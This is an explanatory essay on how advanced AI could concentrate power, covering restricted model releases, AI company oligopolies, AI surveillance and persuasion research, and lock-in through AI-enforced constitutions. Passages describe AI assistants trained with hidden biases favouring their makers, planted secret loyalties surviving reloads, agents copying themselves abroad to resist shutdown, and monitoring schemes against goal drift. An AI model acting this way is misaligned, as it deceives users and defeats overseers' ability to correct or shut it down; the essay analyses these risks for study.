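Companies sometimes keep their strongest models from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it did not plan to release the model to the public, because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic instead gave it to selected partners through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. By Anthropic's own measurements, the model led on 17 of 18 tests, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*.

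This was a sensible precaution if the model was as capable as Anthropic said. It also let one company decide which businesses and agencies could use the best hacking tool available, while everyone else had to rely on those partners to fix the problems they found. R&D World suggests that a shortage of computing power, as well as safety, influenced the decision, since Anthropic was already rationing access to its other models. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each reason mattered, and a company that wanted to keep an advantage for itself could give either one.

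Restricted release also makes it harder to know whether one company is pulling ahead. Rankings such as Epoch's depend largely on models that outsiders can test, so they could rank several companies equally while one of them was using a much better model internally.

One way to reduce the danger is to give dangerous capabilities to several trusted bodies at once, so that no small group has sole access. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended this in *AI-Enabled Coups*. For example, if a president's staff could use a model to plan strategy or search for legal loopholes, the legislature and the courts could use the same model to respond. The bodies would need to be independent of one another and of the developer. Partners that a company chooses from among its customers can help repair software, but they are unlikely to confront the company.

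Sharing the model with more bodies increases the risk of theft, because a thief could steal it from any of them. If each of five bodies had a 2 per cent chance of losing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would lose it would be nearly 10 per cent. The developer can lower this risk by running the model on its own computers and giving the others remote access, but it could then cut them off, so a contract or a law would have to prevent that.

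Anthropic has made a more limited promise to bring in outside evaluators and give them access to its systems comparable to what its employees have, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Evaluators could warn the public that a company was using a far stronger model than it sold, but they could not use that model to defend anyone. They would also need the company's permission to work there unless a law gave them the right to stay.

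### Several companies instead of one

A few companies could together become very hard to remove even if none of them outgrew the others. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic with three competitors, but it could not have replaced all four companies at once. As governments automate more of their work, a government could still be able to drop any one supplier but be unable to do without the group.

In Geddes's account, ruling parties last because rival factions share power, knowing they would all lose if the party fell. Such a group of AI companies might hold together in a similar way, competing for customers while defending the arrangement that kept newcomers out. They might support safety rules that only large companies could afford to follow, sign long contracts for most of the available chips, or give one another access to models that they withheld from everyone else. Each company would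 benefit separately, so they would not need a secret agreement.

AI companies have not shown much solidarity so far. When the Pentagon punished Anthropic, the other companies took the work. Davidson argues that if 51 of 100 equal economic powers combined to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Each member of a group of AI companies would therefore have to worry that the others might exclude it next. He thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could overcome this fear, and a government could also prevent a split by force.

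Open-weight models limit what the group could charge or demand, since a customer who refused its terms could use a model four to six months older. This protection depends on companies, many of them Chinese, that give their models away for their own reasons and could stop. It would also weaken if progress sped up, because a six-month-old model might then be useless against a new one.

Efforts to slow AI down could also strengthen the group. In September 2026, Ghaffary reports, Amodei called for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown, while Sam Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies could set a safe pace themselves. If the leading companies agreed to limit research, none could get far ahead, which would remove the main danger described in this section. But cartels also work by getting competitors to hold back, and companies that enforced the limits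 themselves could use them to keep out newcomers. If a public authority set the limits instead, it could let new companies compete under the same rules as everyone else.

An oligopoly is therefore more likely to lead to entrenchment than a single company that outgrows the world. Its members need only remain indispensable as a group, and several governments already rely on them. Lock-in would be much harder for them, because any member might stop cooperating, merge with another or side with a government against the rest. So far, governments have mostly confronted these companies one at a time, so nobody knows what would happen if a government imposed a costly rule on all of them and they jointly threatened to withdraw their services.

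## Control through surveillance, persuasion and consent

A company or government that nobody could do without would still have to deal with people who wanted it gone. It could find and punish them, stop them from organising, or shape what people want so that few oppose it.

Communist and fascist states did all of this, and it took a lot of staff. In 1989 East Germany, a country of about 16 million people, had a secret police force, the Stasi, with about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informers. That was roughly one employee or informer for every 60 people. The ruling party also ran or banned nearly every union, club and newspaper, so people with the same grievance had trouble finding one another. Propaganda was less reliable, because people learned to fake enthusiasm.

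China's censors later concentrated on posts that might bring crowds together. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts reported in 2013 that the censors deleted such posts even when they supported the government, but left much harsh criticism of officials online.

Technology companies have no police, but they can do some of the same things.

| Method | How totalitarian states used it | What a company could do without police | What limits the company |
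|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and punish | Informers, secret police, camps | Search users' messages and close their accounts | It cannot arrest anyone, and users may have other services |
| Prevent organisation | Bans on independent parties, unions and newspapers | Hide posts, delete groups, switch off a feature | People can meet in person or use another app |
| Shape what people want | Schools, youth movements, propaganda | Rank what people see and train the assistants they consult | Families, rivals and the press influence people too |

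In November 2022, Apple limited AirDrop, which sends files directly between nearby phones, on iPhones sold in China. Users could now accept files from strangers for only ten minutes at a time. Protesters had been using AirDrop to share posters attacking Xi Jinping. Apple later made the same change worldwide and said it would reduce unwanted files. Whatever Apple's motive, a software update restricted a way of sharing files that the police would have found very hard to block.

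### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI surveillance suppresses protest comes from China between 2014 and 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined a list of 9,267 protests, demands and threats, which software had extracted from news reports, with records of 28,023 contracts between facial-recognition companies and police or other security agencies. The researchers picked these contracts out of a database of nearly three million government contracts.

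Beraja and colleagues first asked whether unrest led security agencies to buy more facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below a province, rose by one standard deviation, its agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more in the next quarter. Places with more unrest might differ in other ways, so the researchers also used the weather. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether a local protest happens, but it has no obvious direct effect on what the police buy in the next quarter. The effect was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations, when they used only the unrest that could be predicted from the weather.

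Police buy more equipment where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the equipment look as if it caused unrest. To test whether the purchases worked, Beraja and colleagues compared how much protest-friendly weather increased unrest in prefectures with different amounts of police AI. An extra standard deviation of police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. When police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies, which counts against the idea that the reduction occurred only because prefectures with more AI were richer or better run.

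A year after buying the technology, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. Spending on repression also funded research that improved the tools used for it. Within two years of a first contract that followed unrest, a supplier had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, some of them for commercial customers, and had become about three times as likely to start exporting.

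The purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, so some unmeasured difference between prefectures could still explain part of the result. The estimate of a quarter is also imprecise, and in two of the four versions it is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Chinese censorship could have distorted the news reports, although the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of event. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

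*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a later paper by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy China's facial-recognition technology, above all in years of unrest. American AI exports did not show this pattern.

In late November 2022, crowds in many Chinese cities protested against COVID restrictions, and some people called for Xi to resign. Police later traced participants, partly through their phones, which made it easier to punish them. But surveillance had not prevented the protests, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

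### Six systems in democracies and autocracies

Most countries that use AI surveillance are not China. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems already in use. They wanted credible evidence that each system used AI, a role in surveillance, predictive policing or control of information, a range of political regimes, and enough public information in English. They chose:

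- Flock Safety's number-plate cameras in the United States;
- police vans with live facial recognition in the United Kingdom;
- SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam's city government built to detect welfare fraud;
- Lavender, which the Israeli military used to recommend people in Gaza as targets;
- the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police in Xinjiang use to monitor residents, above all Uyghurs;
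- Sfera, a system for paying by facial recognition on the Moscow metro.

Sania and colleagues followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its present use. They found that many of the features that help authoritarian rule were present in both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected large differences. These shared features included databases that agencies had linked and human checks that were mainly a formality. According to investigative reports, for example, Israeli analysts spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender recommended.

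Sfera shows how the purpose of a centralised system can change. The Moscow authorities introduced it as a convenient way to pay fares, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Some former protesters said police arrested them before major holidays, when no protest had begun. Russia's biometric data law exempts the security services from its restrictions, so no regulator could stop them.

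Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, but the network is fragmented because businesses, homeowners' associations and other customers own the footage they collect. Police officers who search it must record a reason, but investigators found many entries too vague to check. Informal sharing has also let federal agencies get round state laws. If a city cancels its contract, everyone else's cameras keep running, and each participant can say that another is responsible. A private company can evidently build a national surveillance network one local contract at a time, though its customers still decide whom to arrest.

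We cannot tell from the comparison how much each feature matters. Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left the ones that restrain them for later research. That omission is important because Amsterdam shut down SlimmeCheck, the only one of the six systems that officials have formally dismantled, after audits found that it was biased. Six cases are too few to settle much, but the type of regime may have less effect on how a system is built than on whether anyone can get rid of it.

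### Rulers who manage information

Surveillance need not lead to mass terror. In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue that many recent dictators have stayed in power by convincing the public that they are competent. These rulers mostly want credit for roads, jobs and order, whereas Hitler and Stalin wanted to change what people valued. They hold elections, talk like democratic politicians and hide their violence, because open brutality would suggest that they can't govern without it.

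Guriev and Treisman collected records on leaders who took office after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. The share with more than ten political killings a year fell from 62 per cent of those who took office in the 1980s to 28 per cent of those who did so in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59 per cent for the 1970s group to 16 per cent for the 2000s group. Better reporting should have made recent rulers look worse, so the real decline may be larger.

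The theory assumes that educated people with access to independent news can see a bad ruler's failures, but the wider public mostly can't. The ruler therefore has to buy or silence the informed minority. Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief in Peru, Vladimiro Montesinos, paid television stations millions of dollars for favourable coverage. In September 2000, a small cable channel he had not bought broadcast a video of him bribing an opposition congressman. Fujimori had fled to Japan by the end of November.

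Peru's case shows both how cheap this kind of rule is and how fragile it can be. A leak that would hardly have troubled Stalin can bring down a ruler who depends on his reputation. Such a ruler can fall back on force, as Guriev and Treisman think Turkey's president may have done after the attempted coup of 2016. Vladimir Putin, one of their main examples of this kind of ruler, has since done so too. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia made it a crime to "discredit" the army, and courts imposed long prison sentences for criticising the war.

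A company that ran the main sources of news and advice could manage its reputation in much the same way. But if a scandal broke, it could not fall back on force unless a government supplied it.

### How persuasive AI is

Montesinos had to bribe editors and owners one at a time. An AI system can talk to millions of people at once, and it may be better at changing their minds than any human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on AI persuasion, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

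Top performers on the human side could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped to choose the topics and were paid to research them. The table shows the average change in agreement compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
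| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still lost. The gap closed only when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's views shifted than the number of accurate claims. Participants were very poor at spotting false claims.

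In the fourth experiment, each participant could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects are large for a short conversation, but most of the change did not last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no longer measurably more generous when they received a new bonus.

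Lasting political control would require much more than this. The participants had agreed to a paid conversation with a stranger, and nobody argued the other side. They discussed single policies, and moving someone two points on a policy is very different from making them loyal to a ruler for life. In a real campaign both sides could use AI, and their efforts might largely cancel out. To prevent that, a ruler would need to keep rival persuaders away from the public, which would still require censorship and the staff to enforce it.

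A company with a popular assistant can talk to the same person every day for years. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which matters more for political control than any result they reported. They also note that a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had said they had voted. Researchers later estimated that it produced about 340,000 extra votes. If Facebook had shown the reminder only to one party's supporters, it might have changed some close results, and outsiders would have had trouble noticing.

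### Advisers that favour their makers

An AI assistant can affect politics without campaigning for anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Suppose a minister, a journalist and a voter all ask the same assistant about a plan to break up the company that made it. The assistant could give all three accurate answers and still put the strongest argument for the plan last, or leave it out.

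Some experimental evidence suggests that such a bias would work. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant set up to favour one side. Those people were more likely to argue for that side, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had moved towards it. Many people have no firm view on social media, so the effect might be weaker on questions they care about.

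Clumsy attempts to influence people through a chatbot are easy to spot. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed within hours. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the model's instructions and started publishing them. A company that wanted to influence people for years would avoid anything so obvious, and it could train the bias into the model, which the published instructions would not reveal.

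Auditors can test whether a model favours its maker by asking it the same question about the maker and about a competitor, then comparing thousands of answers. The comparison will reveal, for example, whether the model recommends strict regulation for a rival but patience for its own maker. This test would miss a bias that benefits the whole industry, such as a general dislike of taxes on AI companies. Asking another company's model might not help, because it could have the same bias. Auditors would need to compare the answers with those of human experts or of models whose makers have no stake in the issue.

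Users who distrust an AI assistant can check what it tells them, at least while other sources exist. Biased advice becomes much more dangerous if officials no longer employ staff who could do the work without the assistant. A regulator that relied on a company's model to write rules for that company would have trouble telling a good rule from one that merely suits the company.

### Governing people who agree

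These methods all start with people who have their own wishes. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill explains how a dictator could do without totalitarian control by deciding in advance what people will want. He expects that after AGI most beings will probably be AI systems, whose makers can choose their preferences. With enough progress in biology, people could probably choose their children's preferences too. A dictator's subjects could then support him sincerely because someone had designed them to.

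MacAskill's argument holds if the ruler can be certain that nobody will rebel, which would be hard to achieve. In a population of 100 million, a design that worked 99.9 per cent of the time would leave 100,000 people who might resist. Nobody can yet design a person's political opinions. Developers shape the preferences of AI systems but, as with secret loyalties, can't reliably verify the result. A ruler with imperfect tools would probably keep watching people, at least until he trusted the tools more than he feared a revolt.

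People might also change themselves. MacAskill imagines a zealot who makes his faith unshakeable, or a party member who makes his loyalty permanent to prove it is real. If a movement trusted only members who did this, many would do it without a dictator ordering them to.

According to Guriev and Treisman, rulers who can stay in power without killing people have mostly killed fewer. This is one reason to hope that a ruler with nothing to fear would treat people better. But those rulers still depended on popularity, and often on foreign trade and investment, so visible brutality would have hurt them. A ruler whose subjects could not stop supporting him would have nothing to fear, but he would also lose that reason for restraint.

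Rulers have not reliably become kinder once they were secure. Stalin had already defeated his main rivals when he began the Great Terror of 1936 to 1938, which fits Arendt's view that terror grows after real opposition has gone. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they received digital surveillance systems. Local governments then arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that officials have to keep everyone reasonably content when they don't know who their enemies are, but once they know, they can arrest those few and spend less on the rest. A completely secure ruler could be as kind or as cruel as he liked, so his treatment of people would depend on his character. MacAskill argues that people who fight their way to supreme power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and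 could torture their enemies for amusement.

People designed to want what their ruler wants might not be free, even if the ruler is kind. They would be free if freedom meant only that nobody stops you from doing what you want, but the philosopher Isaiah Berlin pointed out that a tyrant could then make people freer by removing their desires. He concluded that freedom depends on which options are open to a person, including ones the person doesn't currently want. Philip Pettit, another philosopher, holds that a slave with a gentle master is unfree because the master could interfere at any time. By either standard, a designed population is unfree if its ruler keeps the power to redesign it, even if the people are happy.

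The best reply is that nobody chooses their first desires. Parents, schools and religions shape children long before the children can agree to it, and we don't usually call those children slaves when they grow up. A person whom a ruler designed to be content might also fairly ask what right we have to call that life bad. But a child normally meets other influences and can grow up to reject what its parents taught, a chance the designed subject doesn't have. Parents also usually have the child's interests partly in mind, whereas the ruler chose the subject's desires for his own benefit.

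Another problem with treating this agreement as consent is that people's acceptance of a government is some evidence that it serves them only if they could have refused. If they could not, they would approve equally of a good ruler and a terrible one, so their approval does not show which they have. Consent of this kind cannot justify anyone's power, whether the designer is a dictator or a company.

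### Mistakes, disobedient machines and citizens with AI

Rulers who punish bad news tend to stop hearing it. During China's Great Leap Forward, officials afraid of looking disloyal reported enormous harvests that did not exist. The state took grain based on their reports, and tens of millions of people starved. In December 1989, Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, called a mass rally to show that he had popular support. The crowd booed him, and he fled the next day.

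MacAskill expects advanced AI to reduce such mistakes, because it could process far more information and forecast further ahead. That is plausible for harvests, which satellites can measure regardless of what officials report. People's opinions are harder to learn, because people who know that a machine is reading everything they write will write what is safe. In a population designed to agree, nobody would have any criticism to hide, and a ruler with a bad idea would hear only approval. Mistakes also don't reliably bring rulers down. Ceaușescu fell, but the Chinese Communist Party survived the worst famine in history.

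AI systems may not do what officials want, either. *Algorithmic A-Legality* describes AI agents that run on computers with many different owners and control their own digital money. It argues that no court can punish such an agent and no single government can shut it down. This is a legal scholar's prediction, and it underrates what a determined state can do to the people and machines an agent depends on. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent removed two chatbots from its messaging service after they gave unpatriotic answers. One had answered "no" when a user asked whether it loved the Communist Party. Agents that can copy themselves abroad would be harder to shut down than a chatbot on one company's servers.

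Citizens can also use these technologies. During the 2020 protests in Belarus, an activist showed how facial recognition could identify masked riot police. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap, persuasive AI could help small charities and local campaigners compete with richer opponents. Guriev and Treisman note that new technology makes it easier for a regime's opponents to coordinate, though it also gives the regime more ways to watch them.

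Governments and protesters can both use technology to identify people, but governments gain more from it because they can arrest the protesters they identify, while protesters can usually only publish a policeman's name. Opponents of a technology company would face a different problem if they organised through its services, because the company could read their plans and close their accounts. They would be safer running an open-weight model on their own computers, even one several months behind the best, provided they could still buy the computers.

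## How a temporary hold on power could become permanent

Automated soldiers, surveillance and a contented population could keep a ruler safe for the rest of his life, but his successor might have different goals. Some dictators have tried to avoid this problem by extending their own lives. According to 80,000 Hours, Kim Il Sung spent public money on longevity research and took blood transfusions from young North Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on life extension, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink.

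Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite a then unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who estimated that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. But they argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years, without anyone having to live for ever. They say little about how likely anyone is to build such institutions.

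### Preserving goals, carrying them out and preventing disruption

A written constitution preserves its founders' goals poorly because they can't write down enough. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem created by a new technology. With AGI, founders could store a mind along with the text, such as a software copy of a human brain or an AI system that had discussed difficult cases with them at length. Centuries later, officials could run it and ask about problems the text doesn't cover.

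Computers can preserve such a mind almost perfectly. If each digit in a stored copy has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, comparing three copies and keeping the majority value cuts the chance of an error to about three in a million, and comparing five cuts it to about one in 100 million. Copies on different continents also protect against fires and earthquakes. Calculations can have the same protection if several machines do each step and pass on the most common answer. A protected version of a calculation with w steps needs roughly w log w steps, so the work per step grows very slowly as the calculation gets longer.

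Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure that AI systems would carry out the stored goals faithfully, since nobody yet knows how to give an AI system goals reliably. But they think rulers would only have to solve an easier version of this problem, because human-level AI would be enough and an institution that could ban all competing AI could use slow, expensive methods to check its own.

A system that began with the right goals might still change them, because it would have to keep learning, and learning sometimes changes what people want. The institution could try several remedies:

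- restore each system regularly to an earlier state that it has already tested;
- have copies that have learned less, and so have had less chance to change, supervise those that have learned more;
- put a difficult question to several fresh copies, give each the facts in a different order, and compare their answers;
- search a system's internal workings for signs that it doubts the original goals.

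If a subject kept causing disagreement, the institution could keep its systems away from that subject. In the extreme case, it could stop all progress in philosophy and technology so that its systems would rarely encounter a question the founders had not considered.

To prevent disruption, the institution would have to start out with no military or economic equal. It could then spread copies of everything it needed around the world, so that only a global disaster could destroy it. Diseases would not affect its AI systems, and nuclear power could keep them running if dust from an asteroid or a volcano blocked the sun for years. By one estimate, chips that rented for about $10 an hour in 2022 had at least the computing power of a human brain. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect the price to fall far enough for the institution to afford a full-time AI watcher for every person.

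They doubt that it would need so many. It might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power, or leaving to set one up in space. They are least certain about hacking, because a single attack might do more damage in a world where one institution ran everything.

### A constitution that AI enforces

MacAskill imagines that one power dominates the world after AGI arrives and its leaders want to make a constitution permanent. They train an AI system to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. They design every military and police machine to obey the constitution, to stop anyone from building machines that don't, and to consult this AI system in disputes. The working systems will learn and change over the years, so the leaders also store unchanged copies of the original system in several places to check them. MacAskill compares consulting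 a stored copy to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution.

Stored copies of the founders would have disagreed about what the Constitution allowed. Madison and Hamilton wrote most of the Federalist essays defending it in 1787 and 1788. In 1791 Madison told Congress that the Constitution did not allow a national bank, but Hamilton persuaded President Washington that it did. In 1816 Madison, by then president, signed the charter of a second national bank. If a copy of Madison stored in 1791 had been given the final say, it would have overruled him. That would have kept the rule stable, but it is hard to say which Madison was more faithful to the Constitution.

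MacAskill's scheme doesn't require world domination. A single country could set up such a system at home, and two countries could bind themselves to a treaty if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that such a treaty could continue even if both parties came to regret it.

### The arithmetic of survival

A regime can last a very long time without being invulnerable. If its annual risk of collapse is a constant h, its chance of surviving T years is (1 − h)^T. It has an even chance of lasting 1,000 years if h is about 0.07 per cent, or one in 1,400.

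| Risk of collapse each year | Years until the chance of survival falls to half | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 5 | Practically none |
| 2% | 34 | About 2 in a billion |
| 0.07% | About 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.01% | About 6,900 | 90% |
| 0.0001% | About 690,000 | 99.9% |

The top two rows use the risks that Geddes and colleagues found for military regimes and for monarchies. A monarchy's yearly risk would have to fall almost thirtyfold to give it an even chance of lasting a millennium. The bottom row matches Toby Ord's estimate, cited by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. Natural disasters would therefore be a minor threat to such a regime compared with people.

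The average risk of losing power can make a very long-lived regime seem far less likely than it is. Suppose that nine regimes out of ten face a 2 per cent risk of losing power each year, and the tenth faces a risk of 0.01 per cent. The average risk is 1.8 per cent, and a regime with that risk would have about one chance in 80 million of lasting 1,000 years. But a regime picked at random from the ten has a 9 per cent chance, almost entirely because it might be the tenth. Whether lock-in is possible depends on whether AI could produce such an exception. Historians can measure the average risk of past regimes quite well, but that average is almost no help in answering this question.

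### Lock-in escape velocity

The formula also holds only if a regime is as vulnerable in its 500th year as in its first. MacAskill's idea of "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers use each secure period to secure one twice as long, does not require this. He gives no probabilities, so those in the table are illustrative. The first period lasts ten years, and the table compares rulers who face a 10 per cent risk of losing power in every period with rulers whose risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each period.

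| Periods survived | Years in power | Chance of getting this far if the risk stays at 10% | Chance if the risk halves each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 30 | 81% | 86% |
| 3 | 70 | 73% | 83% |
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
| No limit | For ever | 0% | 81% |

If the risk of losing power stays the same in every period, the rulers will eventually fall, however small the risk is. If the risk halves each period, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. But because each period is twice as long as the last, even rulers whose risk stays at 10 per cent per period would have a 53 per cent chance of still being in power after 630 years, so the certainty of their eventual fall would be little comfort to their subjects.

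A regime can last forever only if its risk of collapse falls fast enough that the risks in all periods add up to a finite total. Risks of 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on add up to 20 per cent. If the risk instead fell to a half, a third and then a quarter of its original level, the total would grow without limit and the regime would eventually collapse. New dangers therefore have to become rarer quickly, which requires more than rulers who slowly get better at their job.

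Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give some reasons to expect early progress toward permanent stability. Rulers could begin without all the resources or technology it requires, and without even knowing which goals they wanted to make permanent. If AGI packed decades of wars and inventions into a single year, even leaders who only wanted to be safe for their own lifetimes would need institutions far more stable than today's. Once they had built those institutions, making them last a few more centuries might take little extra effort.

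History offers less support for the idea that a regime's risk of losing power falls steadily over time. The East India Company's revenue and army grew for most of a century after Plassey, but then soldiers in the army its success had created mutinied. A regime that replaced its soldiers with machines would avoid that danger, but it might create others, such as a fault that all the machines shared.

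In the example where the risk halves, more than three-quarters of the total chance of collapse falls in the first 30 years. Opponents would have their best opportunity then, perhaps before the rulers had any technology that could keep them in power permanently. If the risk instead began at 50 per cent and halved in the same way, the rulers' chance of lasting for ever would be only 29 per cent. Anything that makes the first decade more dangerous for them therefore has a large effect on whether they last.

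### What a company would need

The dominant power in MacAskill's example could be a company, which can legally exist forever. That legal continuity preserves a company's name and property but not its aims. Nokia, for example, began as a Finnish paper mill in 1865. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that firms, clubs, cities and nations are all roughly immortal, but their values often change greatly.

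A company that wanted permanent aims would first need owners nobody could replace. Shares in an ordinary company pass to buyers and heirs, who may want something different. Founders can avoid this by giving control to a foundation. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk through shares that the foundation's statutes forbid it to sell. But the foundation is still subject to Danish law, and its board members can change their minds. A company with loyal AI could go further and have machines enforce its articles of association, as they would enforce MacAskill's constitution.

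A company would also need control of force. Building a private army would be difficult and would alarm governments, but the company might not need one. A government could give it a permanent contract to run the country's military or tax systems, and both sides could then build machines to enforce the contract. MacAskill describes this method for treaties between countries, but it could also bind a country to a company. In 1858 Parliament took control of India from the East India Company. It could not have done so if machines enforcing British law had also enforced the Company's charter against Parliament.

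A company trying to make its power permanent would find rivals and suppliers the hardest to escape. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. An AI developer that rents computers from one of them can't guarantee that it will enforce a constitution for 1,000 years. Even a company that owned every chip it used would still face foreign governments with armies.

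Some researchers think that space could eventually change this. If a settlement in another star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever arrives first could keep it indefinitely. MacAskill points out that an auction would favour whoever was richest, which could be a company. In a podcast that Forethought's *ForeWord* published in November 2026, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and how rivals might respond by jamming, hacking, firing lasers from the ground or attacking launch sites. SpaceX's launch sites are in the United States, so for now this lead strengthens the American government at least as much as the company.

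A company with permanent owners, its own force and no rivals would fit Max Weber's definition of a state, the body that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate force in a territory, except perhaps for the word "legitimate". A sceptic might therefore say that it would simply be a government, so no company could ever lock in its power. That objection only concerns what to call it, and the people it ruled would be no freer under either name. It would also differ from most governments by openly existing for its shareholders, whereas even bad governments usually claim to act for the people they rule.

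Whether a company counts as a government also matters legally while it is still gaining power. Constitutional rights mostly restrain governments, so a company that took over public functions one by one could avoid those restraints for a long time. American courts faced a small version of this problem in Chickasaw, Alabama, a town owned by a shipbuilding company. A deputy sheriff arrested Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, for handing out religious leaflets on the pavement there. In 1946 the Supreme Court ruled that the town had to respect her freedom of speech despite being privately owned. Later courts refused to extend the ruling to shopping centres or to YouTube. If judges treat a company as a government only once it governs a territory, they may no longer be able to enforce their rulings against it.

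### Whether the goals would stay the same

Hanson accepts that software is immortal in principle, but he thinks MacAskill makes too much of this because software changes and "consistently rots". He also doubts that AGI systems will keep their values in a separate part of the program that learning cannot disturb. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that AGI's values may instead be spread through many habits and intuitions, as people's seem to be, so they suggest resetting systems and using fresh copies as judges.

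Those remedies deal with only part of Hanson's objection. A firm changes partly because its staff change, and an institution could prevent that by using the same AI for ever. But software rots mainly because the world around it changes, and keeping the same AI wouldn't prevent that. If officials restarted an AI judge from 2050 in 2450, it would have to learn 400 years of history from a summary before deciding anything, and whoever wrote the summary could influence the verdict. Giving several copies different summaries would help, but the institution would still have to choose who wrote them.

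Copying is also less effective at guarding against AI mistakes than at protecting stored data. In the earlier example, the chance of error fell quickly because each copy went wrong independently. But copies of the same AI system share its weaknesses, so an argument that misled one would probably mislead the rest. Copying would also preserve any fault in the original, so if someone had planted a secret loyalty in MacAskill's constitutional AI, every reload would restore it.

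A ruler who wanted to use AI to stay in power permanently would have to choose between being able to fix mistakes and preventing change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could guarantee that its AI would not be used to trample on other states, notes that many safety researchers want to be able to modify an AI system's goals in case something goes wrong. A guarantee that lasted through many generations of AI would probably require suppressing that ability. The paper predicts that control over many generations would be even harder than controlling one system, which is already difficult.

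Rulers could avoid some of these problems by stopping all change, so that the old goals always fitted the world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a civilisation could last millions of years on Earth if it was willing to stagnate. But only an institution without rivals could safely do this. A company that stopped inventing would lose to one that didn't, so it would have to remove its competitors first.

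The argument depends on technology that does not exist. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge this, and also that they cannot rule out every source of drift. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, but this is a judgement, not the result of a statistical model. The evidence is strong for storing data but very weak for keeping goals constant. The first widely used chatbots appeared in 2022, so nobody has yet watched a general-purpose AI system pursue the same goals for even ten years.

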